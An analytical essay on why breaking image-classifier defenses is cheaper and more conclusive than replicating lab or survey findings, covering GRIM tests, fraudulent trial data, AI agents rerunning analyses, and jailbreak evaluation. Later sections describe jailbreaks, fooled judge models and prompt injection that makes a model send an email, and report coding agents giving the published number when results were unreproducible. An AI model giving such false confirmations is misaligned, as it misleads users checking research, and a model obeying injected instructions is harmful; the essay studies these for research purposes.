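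Under the inequality from the first section, with the chances invented there for a laboratory finding, a volunteer's expected return from a replication is 15% of the reward. At $100 an hour, the average cost in the cancer project equals about 13 weeks of an expert's labor, so the reward would have to be worth about 88 weeks to justify it. The survey of 502 people costs the equivalent of about 2.4 weeks, which a reward worth 16 weeks would justify. On these assumptions, few volunteers would attempt the laboratory work, but survey replications could become worthwhile if rewards rose moderately or if people accepted failed replications moderately more readily.

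So far, large replication projects have depended on sponsors. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, paid for the cancer project. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and XTX Markets, a trading firm, are supporting the Center for Open Science's *Replicability Project* on health behavior.

### The price of a failed attempt

The cancer team completed 50 of its 193 planned experiments (26%). Carlini and colleagues got 46 of 211 defenses to run for *AutoAdvExBench* (22%). These similar rates measure different things.

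The *AutoAdvExBench* figure is for papers, while the cancer figure is for experiments. The cancer team completed at least one experiment for 23 of the 53 papers it chose, or 43%. Carlini and colleagues had also removed every paper without public code before counting, whereas the cancer team chose papers for their influence, whether or not their authors had shared anything.

The endpoints also differ. A defense counted as a success once it ran, before the work of attacking it began, while a cancer experiment counted only once the laboratory had finished it. Carlini and colleagues gave up on most of the defenses after a few hours, whereas the cancer team worked for years and asked the original authors for help. Without that help, and with only a few hours per experiment, the team could not have written a complete protocol for any of the 193 experiments.

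SCORE's replicators completed replications for 164 of the 198 papers they started on, or 83%, partly because they judged feasibility before choosing which papers to replicate. The cancer team chose its experiments first and only then found out which ones it could do.

The bigger difference between the cancer project and *AutoAdvExBench* is how much it cost to discover that a check wouldn't work. Released code tends to fail for mundane reasons. *Landseer* (2026), a study that tried to combine published machine learning defenses, lists one that depended on an outdated version of Nvidia's GPU software and another that lacked files needed for CIFAR-10. An outsider may find such problems on the first attempt to run the code. If an attempt takes three hours, as assumed earlier, giving up on a defense costs about $300.

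The cancer team usually found out much later that it couldn't complete a replication. Designing a protocol and getting it through peer review took an average of 49 weeks, and only then could preparations begin. The laboratories then started 26 experiments that they never finished, and six papers with accepted protocols produced no completed experiments. If the work on those six papers cost as much as the average, the team spent about $315,000 on it. It may well have cost less, since some of the experiments never started, but even a fraction of that would pay for hundreds of failed attempts to run a defense.

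A failed attempt takes only a few hours, so attackers can try several defenses and keep the ones that run. Ten attempts at three hours each take less than a working week. If each has a 22% chance of success, the attacker has about a 91% chance of getting at least one defense running. At the cancer project's average cost, a laboratory that tried to replicate ten papers would need about $526,000, and would have to commit much of it before knowing which experiments it could finish.

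## What can be checked from partial data

Outsiders can also check a study without repeating it, by looking for errors in its published numbers or by rerunning its analysis. They don't have to pay for mice or volunteers, and mainly need time to get the data and work through it. How much they can find out depends on how much of the data they have.

| What the outsider holds | What it can reveal | What remains unknown |
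|---|---|---|
| Published averages, percentages and test results | Impossible or very unlikely numbers | Why a number is wrong, and whether the claim is true |
| Data the authors send on request | Anything from a few averages to the full records | Whether authors who don't reply have something to hide |
| A record for each participant | Copied rows, impossible values, averages that don't match the paper | Whether anyone really took the measurements |
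| Data with the analysis code | Whether the analysis gives the published results | Whether the data are genuine and the analysis is suitable |

### Published statistics

Data sleuths, outsiders who look for errors or fabrication in published work, can always start with the published statistics. Suppose 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 3.48. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so a mean of 3.48 is impossible. This check, called the GRIM test, takes about a minute.

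The test shows that a number was misreported, but not why. Someone may have mistyped the mean, or 21 people may have answered, since 73/21 rounds to 3.48. The test also doesn't check the study's claim. If a second group had a mean of 5.10, the difference between the groups would be about the same whether the correct mean was 3.45 or 3.50.

The GRIM test also needs a small sample. With n whole-number answers, and n below 100, only n of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur. If an error is equally likely to produce any ending, then

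chance of catching a wrong mean = 1 − n/100

With 20 whole-number answers, 80% of two-decimal means are impossible. The test can't catch anything once there are 100 or more answers, because every two-decimal mean is then possible. The original studies that SCORE's researchers tried to replicate had a median sample of 206, so for at least half of them the test would be useless even if the sample were split into two equal groups and each group's mean were checked separately.

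Randomized trials allow a different test, because when researchers assign patients to treatments at random, any difference between the groups in age or height before treatment should be due to chance. The test gives each difference a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large, and combines these into one value for the whole trial. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) applied the test to 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, where he was an editor. He found 25 with a combined value below 0.01, when genuine randomization would produce about five, or 1%. Some of the excess may be innocent, because the calculation treats measurements such as height and weight as unrelated.

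The test is most powerful when one researcher has published many trials, because small oddities in individual trials add up. In 2012 Carlisle reported that proper randomization was very unlikely to have produced the baseline figures in one researcher's trials. The investigation that followed led to 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*.

The test is much weaker for a single trial. Carlisle eventually found false data in 73 of the 526 trials, mostly by other means, and 61 of those 73 had combined values above 0.01. A journal that investigated only trials below that threshold would have missed 84% of the trials with false data.

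Even an extreme result doesn't establish fraud. PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, had a combined value below 10⁻²¹, and its journal investigated and retracted the paper. But Carlisle says it was the only one of his earlier discoveries that didn't involve deceit. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* criticizes the opposite inference, made by a team that had screened trials in spine journals, found no sign of systematic fraud and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. It argues that published numbers can reveal errors and impossible values, but that only an investigation can determine their cause.

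### Individual patient records

*Anaesthesia* also asked some of the trial authors for a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. A typical paper reports about ten summary numbers for the patients' baseline measurements, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle colored repeated values, plotted columns in their original order, looked for runs of identical numbers and recalculated the published averages. He labeled a trial "zombie" if he judged that false data had fatally flawed it.

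| | 153 trials with patient records | 373 trials without |
|---|---|---|
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Fatally flawed | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

One of the fatally flawed trials went through five revisions and appeared in the journal before anyone asked for its records. The spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns. When Carlisle sorted it by age, height and weight, he saw that someone had copied whole segments. In another trial, he didn't notice repeated sequences of numbers until the fourth revision. The authors said an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

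The two groups in the table differed from the start. Until March 2019 the journal requested records only for trials that already looked suspicious, which would exaggerate the benefit of having records, but it made only 16 such requests. After that it asked for records from all authors in the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, and it also obtained some from other countries. By Carlisle's counts, about 44% of the 137 spreadsheets from this second period contained false data, so earlier suspicion can't explain most of the difference.

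The choice of countries affects the rate of fatal flaws much more than the rate of false data. In the second period, 48 of the 108 spreadsheets from the seven countries (44%) contained false data, as did 12 of the 29 from elsewhere (41%). But Carlisle judged 34 of the 108 trials fatally flawed and only one of the 29. The high rate of false data may therefore apply widely, while the 26% rate of fatal flaws probably does not.

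"False data" includes incorrect calculations as well as invented patients. The journal published two of the trials after helping their authors correct what the editors considered minor, unintentional errors. Carlisle says the main weakness of his study is that it records his own opinion. He had no fixed threshold for calling a trial fatally flawed, and he trusted authors less if they had submitted a flawed trial before. He also knows that he overlooked some false data, because he sometimes found more on a second or third reading.

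Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 trials from the second period. The journal had patient records for all 35 trials that it had judged bad enough to retract, and it had found false results in only two of the trials without records. This doesn't independently confirm Carlisle's figures, since it relies on the journal's earlier verdicts. Bramley and colleagues also tried to distinguish the 35 from the rest using features visible to any reader. All 35 were single-center trials and they tended to have fewer authors, but nothing identified them reliably.

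Inspecting records takes time, though far less than running a new trial. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on the published trial with the copied segments. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, that is at least $2,400, compared with an average of more than $52,000 per paper in the cancer replication project.

### Asking the authors

Most readers never see records like these. Of the 209 trials that Bramley and colleagues examined, 175 (84%) did not offer to share patient data, and none offered code.

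Authors are more willing to share data when a journal asks. From June 2023 to February 2024, *Anaesthesia* requested patient records and statistical code for the trials it sent to reviewers. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that the journal received the records for 59 of 68 trials (87%), but complete code for only 24 (35%). Some groups sent documents labeled as code that contained none, so a lack of technical skill may partly explain the missing code. In six cases (9%), researchers reported errors in their own manuscripts after the journal requested the data.

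Unlike most outsiders, a journal can reject a paper if its authors refuse to share raw data. Bramley suggests that this difference in incentives may explain why so many authors cooperated. The cancer replication team, which asked years after publication, got raw data for only about 16% of the experiments whose data wasn't already public. The fields and the requests also differ, so incentives may account for only part of the gap.

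Sometimes even a paper's own authors don't have the records. Two papers on COVID-19 relied on patient data from the company Surgisphere, and only one of their authors could get access to the data. The journals retracted both papers.

### Data and code in the social sciences

Miske and colleagues searched online for the data and code behind their sample of 600 SCORE papers, then emailed the authors for anything missing. They obtained both for 122 papers, data alone for 24, code alone for another 24, and neither for 430 (72%). These counts come from the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from those given earlier.

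For 37 of the papers without authors' data, the team found the original source and rebuilt the dataset. It reran the analyses for 145 papers in all. It counted a result as precise if every number matched, and as approximate if effects were within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05.

| What the researchers had | Papers tested | Precise | Precise or approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
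| Data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Source data to rebuild | 40 | 11% | 38% |
| All papers | 145 | 53% | 72% |

Some papers had several claims, so the team weighted the claims to give each paper equal influence. The paper counts here are rounded. When several analysts had tested the same claim, the team kept the result closest to the original, which somewhat inflates the rates.

Papers without code don't necessarily contain more mistakes. An analyst working from source data has to guess which participants the authors excluded and how they combined the answers, and a wrong guess looks the same as an error in the paper. Authors who share code may also be more careful. Miske and colleagues stress that a failed reproduction doesn't make a finding wrong and a successful one doesn't make it right. For example, the analysis of the medical student's invented data could have reproduced perfectly if the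 data had come with working code.

Even with an experiment's data and code, an outsider can only reanalyze measurements that someone else made, while an attacker with a released model can take new ones.

Most papers couldn't be tested because their data weren't available. Counting those papers as failures lowers the share that reproduced at least approximately from 72% to about 17%. The lower figure is a fair measure of how many papers an outsider can verify, but a poor measure of how many are accurate, since many authors who didn't share data may have reported their results correctly.

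### AI agents and the price of labor

Rerunning a published analysis can take days, much of it spent installing software, correcting file paths and matching output to printed tables. AI agents can now do most of this. For *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) built an automated workflow and ran it on 384 papers published between 2010 and 2025 in three leading political science journals. Claude, Anthropic's language model, directs the work and decides how to recover from errors. Fixed programs run each paper's code and compare the output with the published regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one quantity is associated with another. A paper counted as fully reproducible only if every coefficient in its main regression tables matched to the printed number of decimals.

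| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| No data and code posted | 109 |
| Restricted data | 24 |
| Some coefficients not reproduced | 14 |
| Fully reproduced | 237 |

The workflow fully reproduced 237 of the 251 papers with accessible materials (94%), after repairing coding errors in ten of them. The median paper that went through the whole process took less than ten minutes, and the most complex took about an hour. Xu and Yang also reran a specialized statistical check on 92 papers within days. An earlier team had taken about four years to run it on 67 papers, though Xu and Yang could reuse that team's methods and some of its files.

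In one of their examples, a study of vote buying in Colombia, the workflow reproduced 31 of 35 coefficients in under four minutes without human help. The other four depended on survey data missing from the study's public files, apparently because the survey's owner restricts access.

*AutoAdvExBench* got only 22% of released defenses to run, but spent just a few hours on most of them. The political science papers also had an advantage, because their journals began requiring shared files and eventually tested them before publication. The comparison suggests that checking files before publication saves outsiders a lot of work, but it doesn't show that social scientists write better code.

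Agents vary widely in how well they handle untidy files. *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues) introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. Apart from a few deliberately impossible tasks, it included only results that had come out the same in three manual runs, so failures came from the agent. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. The figures for Codex, OpenAI's agent, were 62.1% and 35.8%. Codex often stopped when a software package was missing or when the code pointed to a folder on the author's own computer.

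Agents can approximately reproduce many results without the original code if they have the data. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* on 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers had already reproduced. One model extracted a description of each paper's methods, leaving out the results, and another wrote new code from that description. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the new coefficients had the same sign as the originals, and more than 70% fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. Both are much looser standards than an exact match. Most of the errors arose because the original papers hadn't described their methods fully, so a better agent would still have to guess.

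Someone also has to check that the agent did the work. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks where data or code was missing, so the correct answer was that the result couldn't be reproduced. Claude Code and Codex got all ten right when they saw only the files. When they could also read the paper, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to give the published number instead. Kohler and colleagues saw similar copying in early tests, so they hid the results. An outsider who gives an agent a paper and its files and asks whether the result holds up may therefore get a false confirmation.

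A randomized trial found no measurable advantage from AI assistance. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%, and teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT reproduced 37%. The AI-led teams also took longer. Teams without AI found significantly more of the major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams did.

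The tools probably explain much of the difference in reproduction rates. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, while the other studies used agents designed to run code and fix what breaks, and Brodeur and colleagues regard 37% as a likely lower bound. Their result on major errors is harder to explain this way. Xu and Yang's workflow tests whether code produces the printed numbers, so a paper passes even if a mistake in the code produced them. Agents have made running an analysis much less work, but there is less evidence that they have made it easier to judge whether the analysis is right.

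Cheaper labor also can't make up for missing data. If the agents had fully reproduced every accessible paper in Xu and Yang's sample, the total would have risen only from 237 to 251, or from 62% to 65% of the 384 papers. If usable data and code had been available for all 384 papers, and the agents had still reproduced 94% of them, the total would have been about 363. In the inequality from the first section, agents reduce r, the cost of running a test, but do little to reduce a, the cost of access.

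Journals have more influence over access. In Xu and Yang's sample, the estimated share of fully reproducible papers rose from 30% before the three journals adopted their transparency rules to 80% afterward. Miske and colleagues found data for 16% of papers in journals without sharing or checking rules, compared with 66% to 100% in journals that had them. Neither study can separate the effect of the rules from other differences between journals and periods. But such rules spread slowly. The share of journals in SCORE's sample that required authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% by mid-2025.

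## Why a successful attack settles more than a failed replication

Cost and access account for only one side of the inequality in the first section. The other side includes d, the chance that others accept a failure as settling the matter. If d is much higher for attacks than for replications, researchers have more reason to attack a defense than to replicate an experiment, even when the two cost the same. It is probably higher for attacks because one example can refute a claim about the worst case, while most laboratory and survey findings are claims about an average.

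### Worst cases and averages

Robust accuracy rests on a minimum. For each permitted alteration x′ of a test picture x, score the model 1 if it classifies x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The model's score on the picture is then

s(x) = the minimum, over every permitted x′, of the score on x′

Robust accuracy is the average of s(x) over all the test pictures. An attack tries only some of the alterations and may miss the minimum, so the accuracy it measures is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

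Suppose three attacks on the same model reduce its accuracy to 48%, 31% and 6%. Its robust accuracy is then at most 6%. The average, about 28%, has no useful meaning, and a hundred more attacks that each left accuracy at 60% would not raise the bound. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to combine attacks picture by picture, counting the model as wrong on a picture if any attack fools it. If the model classifies six pictures in a hundred correctly under the strongest attack, and a weaker attack fools it on two of those six, the bound drops to 4%.

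Suppose three replications of a psychology experiment, each with 100 people per group, find effects of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.06 standard deviations. Each estimate has a standard error of about √(2/100) = 0.14. The 95% confidence interval for the weakest result runs from about −0.22 to 0.34, so on its own it would count as a failed replication. But chance could produce this much spread even if all three studies measured the same effect. It therefore makes sense to pool the results, which gives an average of 0.28 with a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.44. The failed replication lowers the average but doesn't override the other two results.

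This difference comes from the type of claim, so it doesn't always match the divide between fields. Researchers who report a model's average accuracy on ordinary pictures face the same sampling error as psychologists. And showing that a reported mean is mathematically impossible is as conclusive as breaking a defense, although it refutes only the printed number.

A third party can also easily confirm a break. The attacker can release the altered pictures, and anyone with the model can measure the alterations, run the model and count its mistakes, without knowing how the attacker found the pictures. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 pictures would take about two seconds. Measuring the alterations would have shown that they were too large in the first attack on Fort's defense. If a defense uses randomness, the checker has to run each picture several times, because the model's answer can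 change. Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* around such attacks partly because they are easy to verify.

### The experimenters' regress

A failed replication is harder to interpret than a successful attack, because the replicator may have done the experiment badly. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this problem among physicists searching for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space.

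Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built a detector from a large aluminum bar that should vibrate when a gravitational wave passes. In 1969 he claimed to detect about seven peaks a day. Six other experiments found nothing. According to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's seminar handout on Collins's account, Weber criticized all six experiments, and his critics criticized five of them.

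*Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) explains why the negative results didn't settle the matter. Experiments depend on skills that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that someone has done one properly is that it gives the right result. But the physicists disagreed about what the right result was. They needed a good detector to find out whether waves were reaching the Earth, but they couldn't tell whether a detector was good without knowing whether it should find waves. Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress.

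Some of Weber's critics tried to escape the circle by calibrating their detectors. They sent electrostatic pulses into their bars and persuaded Weber to do the same, and the results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. Another researcher objected that a pulse at one end of a bar isn't the same as a wave acting on the whole bar.

Most physicists had rejected Weber's claim by 1975, but scholars disagree about why. Collins emphasizes how certain scientists worked to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. According to Cardiff University's summary of Collins's work, the physicist Richard Garwin was the first to publish unambivalent statements against Weber, and others followed. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists have rational ways to validate a result, such as checking the instruments and eliminating sources of error. An article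 in Nautilus finds the critics' results far more credible than Weber's. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) concludes that the dispute was both social and evidential. Even if Franklin is right that the evidence justified the verdict, physicists needed about six years and several detectors to reach it.

A successful attack avoids the regress because its outcome shows that the attacker was competent enough. If the altered pictures are within the limits and fool the model, it doesn't matter whether the attacker found them by skill or by luck.

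Psychologists have had similar disputes. Frances Rauscher reported in the 1990s that listening to Mozart improved people's spatial abilities, but later studies failed to find the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* recounts her reply that the effect applied only to spatio-temporal tasks, whereas the later studies had tested spatial recognition. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that further experiments can test such a reply, so such disputes can be resolved, but each round requires another study.

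Critics of a project that tried to replicate 100 psychology studies named six replications that they thought differed too much from the originals. The replicators answered that the original authors had endorsed three of the six, and that replications more similar to the originals had been no more likely to succeed.

### The Ewing's sarcoma replication

The cancer biology project's advance review of protocols didn't prevent a similar argument over Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. In a 2012 *Nature* paper, Garnett and co-authors reported that Ewing's sarcoma cells were unusually sensitive to the drug olaparib. Vanden Heuvel, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Study*, repeated the comparison with osteosarcoma, another bone cancer. For each cell line (a population of cells that laboratories keep growing), they recorded the dose that cut the number of colonies by at least 90%.

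| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Ewing's lines, median dose (range) | 1 µM (0.32–1) | 1 µM (0.1–10) |
| Osteosarcoma lines, median dose (range) | 3.2 µM (1–10) | 3.2 µM (3.2–10) |
| Effect size, Cliff's d | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.62 to 0.99 | −0.24 to 0.74 |

Cliff's d (unrelated to the d in the inequality) compares every Ewing's line with every osteosarcoma line. It is 1 if the Ewing's line is always more sensitive and 0 if neither type tends to be. The medians matched the original exactly, but the Ewing's lines varied much more, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Each study tested only five Ewing's lines, so one or two unusual lines could change the result.

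Pooling the studies gave a statistically significant effect of 0.63 (p = 0.029), but the confidence interval, −0.10 to 0.92, included zero. The replicators explain that the interval is asymmetric while the p-value assumes a symmetric distribution, and that statisticians haven't agreed on how to handle this. A reader could therefore cite the pooled result as evidence for or against the effect.

The replicators couldn't obtain any of the original Ewing's lines, and Vanden Heuvel and Bullenkamp told the reviewers so in *Registered report* before the experiment. The reviewers called this "unfortunate" but didn't ask for different lines or warn that the substitution would prevent a fair test. After seeing the result, the reviewers and editors said that using fewer and different lines could certainly explain it, and they required the word "inconclusive" in the abstract.

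The reviewers had a better case on another experiment, which tested whether cells became less sensitive to olaparib when researchers suppressed a gene typical of Ewing's sarcoma. The original team had reduced the gene's activity by about 94%, but the replicators managed only 65% and saw no change in sensitivity. The reviewers had asked beforehand how much suppression would make a negative result meaningful. An agreed threshold would have left less to argue about, but the replicators declined to set one, saying that nobody knew what level was necessary.

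Vanden Heuvel and colleagues refused to use the word "inconclusive" and objected to treating positive results as conclusive but null results as inconclusive. The published abstract instead mentions the different cell lines and weaker suppression as possible reasons for the outcome. Errington and colleagues report that reviewers also questioned the timing of one experiment, although the original had used the same design.

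The substitute cell lines can't fully explain the failed replication, because in a third experiment the replicators used the same engineered mouse cells as the original team and still didn't see the reported sensitivity. But the replicators name other differences they couldn't easily control, including genetic changes that accumulate in cell lines, the oxygen level around the cells and the potency of the drug solution. Someone who believes the original finding can point to any of these, and testing each would take another experiment.

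### How much one failure should count

A replication can be informative without being conclusive. Earp and Trafimow, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, use Bayes's theorem to work out how much a failure should change a reader's confidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of failure if the finding is true ÷ chance of failure if it is false)

In one example, a reader thinks a finding is 50 times as likely to be true as false. If a failed replication is half as likely when the finding is true as when it is false, the odds fall from 50 to 25, and the reader is still confident in the finding. It takes ten failures, each 0.5 to 0.8 times as likely if the finding is true as if it is false, to bring the odds down to 0.54, where the reader thinks the finding is more likely false than true.

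By the same formula, a break is stronger evidence than a failed replication. A valid break can't happen if the defense's claim is true, so a break confirmed by outsiders can mislead only if everyone has missed a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens for 0.5% of true claims, while attackers find and confirm a break for 50% of false ones. The ratio is then 0.01, so one break lowers the odds that the claim is true from 50 to 0.5, about as much as the ten failed replications did.

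A failed attack changes the odds that a defense is sound much less. If an attack exposes 60% of flawed defenses, it fails against all the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones, so its failure multiplies those odds by 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. If it exposes only 20% of flawed defenses, the multiplier is 1.25. More attacks help only if they are different enough to find different flaws.

The experimenters' regress therefore returns when an attack fails, since the defense may be sound or the attacker may have made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues recommend calibrating a new attack by trying it on defenses that others have already broken, or on a model deliberately made vulnerable. This catches an attack that doesn't work at all. But like the pulses in Weber's bar, the known case may differ from the new one in a way that matters.

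Random testing can miss rare failures that a good attack would find. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a proof guaranteed 20% and the strongest attack left accuracy at 47%, the true figure would lie between the two. But researchers can prove such bounds only for some models, usually ones designed for the purpose, and only for the images they check. In 2019 the guarantees were also far weaker than the robustness that the best unproven defenses appeared to have.

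Inexpensive attacks make it easy to refute a defense, but confirming one is still much harder. Adversarial training earned its reputation by surviving attacks from people skilled at breaking defenses, and a newly published defense hasn't had time to do that.

### Disputes over what counts as a break

Defenders can still argue that an attacker tested the wrong claim. Carlini and colleagues describe a defense claimed to withstand changes with a total size of up to 1.5 (the square root of the sum of their squares). An attacker might instead change each color value by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, so changing them all by 0.1 gives a total size of about 5.5, well over the limit. Fooling the model this way may show that the defense has little practical use, but it doesn't count as a break, because the defenders never claimed to withstand such changes.

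Other disputes are about the copy of the defense that was attacked, as with SABRE. Defenders can also repair a broken defense and claim that the new version works. Testing that claim takes a new attack, because the old one is weak evidence against the new version unless the repair left the original flaw in place.

These arguments are usually easier to end than the one over Ewing's sarcoma. Anyone with the released model and a stated limit on the alterations can test whether the break is valid. The best evidence of how readily defenders accept breaks comes from Tramèr's study, in which twelve of thirteen teams, or about 92%, acknowledged that the attacks succeeded. That is close to the invented value of 0.9 used for d in the first section. But those attackers were well known and courteous to the defenders, and others might meet more resistance.

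### When success depends on a judge

Attacks on language models are often harder to score than attacks on picture classifiers, whose answers either match the label or don't. In a jailbreak, someone writes a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards to produce harmful content. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, that "harmful" has no formal definition, so someone has to decide whether the text is harmful.

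To decide whether an attack succeeded, researchers first used crude rules, such as searching the answer for particular phrases. They now usually use another language model to judge the answer. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing dangerous, and attackers can fool them too. People also struggle, since someone without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

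Suppose a jailbreak gets answers to 40 of 100 harmful requests. A lenient judge counts all 40, while an expert finds usable instructions in only 12. Anyone with the model's weights can rerun the prompts and get the same 40 answers, but rerunning them doesn't show whether the attack succeeded 40% of the time or 12%. Experts may also disagree about which answers are usable. So even with open weights, the result is harder to confirm than a break of an image classifier.

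The judge can also make a defense look better than it is. If the defenders add a filter that resembles the judge, the filter will block the answers the judge would have flagged and let through the ones the judge misses. The defense then gets a nearly perfect score even though harmful answers still reach the user.

Threat models are also looser for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker on an image classifier can make only small changes to the image, but researchers usually let a jailbreaker write any prompt at all. Yet some prompts obviously shouldn't count, such as one that supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find stronger jailbreaks by hand than automated methods do, so surviving an automated attack is even weaker evidence for a language model defense than for an image classifier defense. Companies also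 change closed models without announcing it, which makes results harder to compare.

Some researchers are more optimistic about the definition problem, arguing that preventing jailbreaks is simpler than classifying pictures because certain outputs are unacceptable in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so it's hard to say what the model must never produce. Still, if a developer claims that a model will never give instructions for a particular weapon, one answer that experts agree is usable refutes the claim. The choice of judge matters most when researchers compare success rates or argue over borderline answers.

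Some attacks on language models have clear outcomes. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. If the attacker tells the model to send an email, anyone can check whether it sent one. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding focus on well-defined problems like this, even if they are narrower than real threats. They also think a serious danger is worth demonstrating even if nobody can measure it precisely.

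### A million-dollar attack and a one-dollar experiment

If attacking a defense cost $1 million but settled the matter beyond doubt, and anyone could retest a laboratory finding for $1 but no single retest ever settled it, which field would develop a habit of trying to break published results?

At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, a reward worth ten 40-hour weeks comes to $40,000. Even if the attack were certain to succeed, a volunteer would lose $960,000. A government or a large company might occasionally pay for an attack, and everybody would accept the result, but most defenses would go untested.

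For the laboratory finding, let q be 0.5 and d only 0.01. With the same reward, the expected return is $200, so a retest is easily worth a dollar and people would run many. What they learned would depend on why a single retest is inconclusive. If chance is the only problem, they can pool the results. Suppose each failure multiplies the odds by 0.9. Starting from 50 to 1, it would take 38 failures, costing $38, to make the finding more likely false than true. Low cost would then make up for the weakness of each test. But if critics and supporters disagree about whether the test measures the right thing, all 38 retests share that problem, and repeating them would do almost nothing to settle the argument.

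A field whose attacks were only cheap or only conclusive would not have the habit of re-attacking that developed around image defenses, where attacks are both. Comparing image defenses with cancer experiments can't show how much each property contributes to that habit, because image defenses have both. Jailbreaks of open-weight models offer a better comparison, since they are cheap to attempt but people often disagree about whether they succeeded.

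## Whether cheap checking produces a culture of breaking

Several fields have had fairly cheap checks for years without forming a habit of refuting published work, and cryptographers broke one another's designs even when doing so was slow and expensive. Both cases count against the assumption behind the argument from cost, that researchers check more, and more combatively, where checking is cheap. In the best-known account of what cheap checking does to a field, the predicted effect is faster progress.

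### Frictionless reproducibility

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes machine learning's rapid progress to three practices. Researchers share their data, they share code that others can rerun exactly, and they compete on public challenges, each with a common dataset, a numerical score and a leaderboard. He calls it frictionless reproducibility when anyone can use all three immediately and without permission. A researcher can then rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and see whether the score improves.

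Donoho argues that progress is slower if shared data, shared code or a common task is missing. The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict film ratings, had shared data and a leaderboard, but the teams didn't widely share code, so outsiders couldn't build on their work. Clinical researchers often can't share patient data. Exploratory studies may share both data and code, but they lack a common task that would make a large audience care about the result.

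Donoho almost contradicts the argument that easy checking produces a culture of breaking, because he thinks easy reproduction lets researchers verify a result and so trust it. He recalls that researchers used to piece together an experiment from partial code and the text of the paper, and kept running into undocumented steps. This made experienced researchers skeptical of nearly everyone else's results. He does expect a community that shares everything to review work critically, but the usual outcome is a better method, which can move a team down a leaderboard without showing that its claims were false.

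His account also implies that low cost alone doesn't make people check. He says the score makes researchers everywhere want to reproduce a result, because it gives them one number to argue about and beat.

Image defenses are also scored. In most challenges, competitors use their own methods to raise the same number, but here a defender tries to raise a model's robust accuracy and an attacker tries to lower it on the same model. The attacker can do well only by showing that the defender's figure was too high. This may explain why competition and open code led to so many refutations here, when elsewhere in machine learning they mostly led to new methods.

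Donoho's evidence is mostly his own observation over almost 50 years, and he doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. He mentions in a footnote that companies spent billions on salaries and computing for deep learning, which could account for part of the pace. Robustness research also fits his argument poorly, because it has shared data, public code and a leaderboard but may not have progressed quickly. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, describes a graph from a talk she had just seen in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, a blog post by Andrew Gelman. The graph showed that certified robustness, the kind that researchers can prove, had barely improved on standard benchmarks in seven or eight years. This is a secondhand account of one graph, and accuracy under actual attacks may have improved more. Still, it suggests that a field can refute a lot of work without progressing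 quickly.

### The replies to Donoho

In *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, one of 16 replies published with Donoho's article, Gelman (2024) agrees that every reduction in friction helps, but points out that open and honest researchers can still produce bad science. He also reports complaints from computer scientists that much of the work at their top conferences remains unreproducible, which he blames on incentives. If a professor supervises many students, and each must present several breakthroughs a year, the group will be tempted to tune its methods to the problem at hand and leave out the details. The cost of access in the first section's inequality therefore depends partly on what the field rewards, so the two explanations overlap.

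Gelman wants others to find faults in his work, and he describes writing code that they "can try to break", because failures lead to fixes. This kind of breaking is part of developing a method, and neither side needs to treat it as a dispute.

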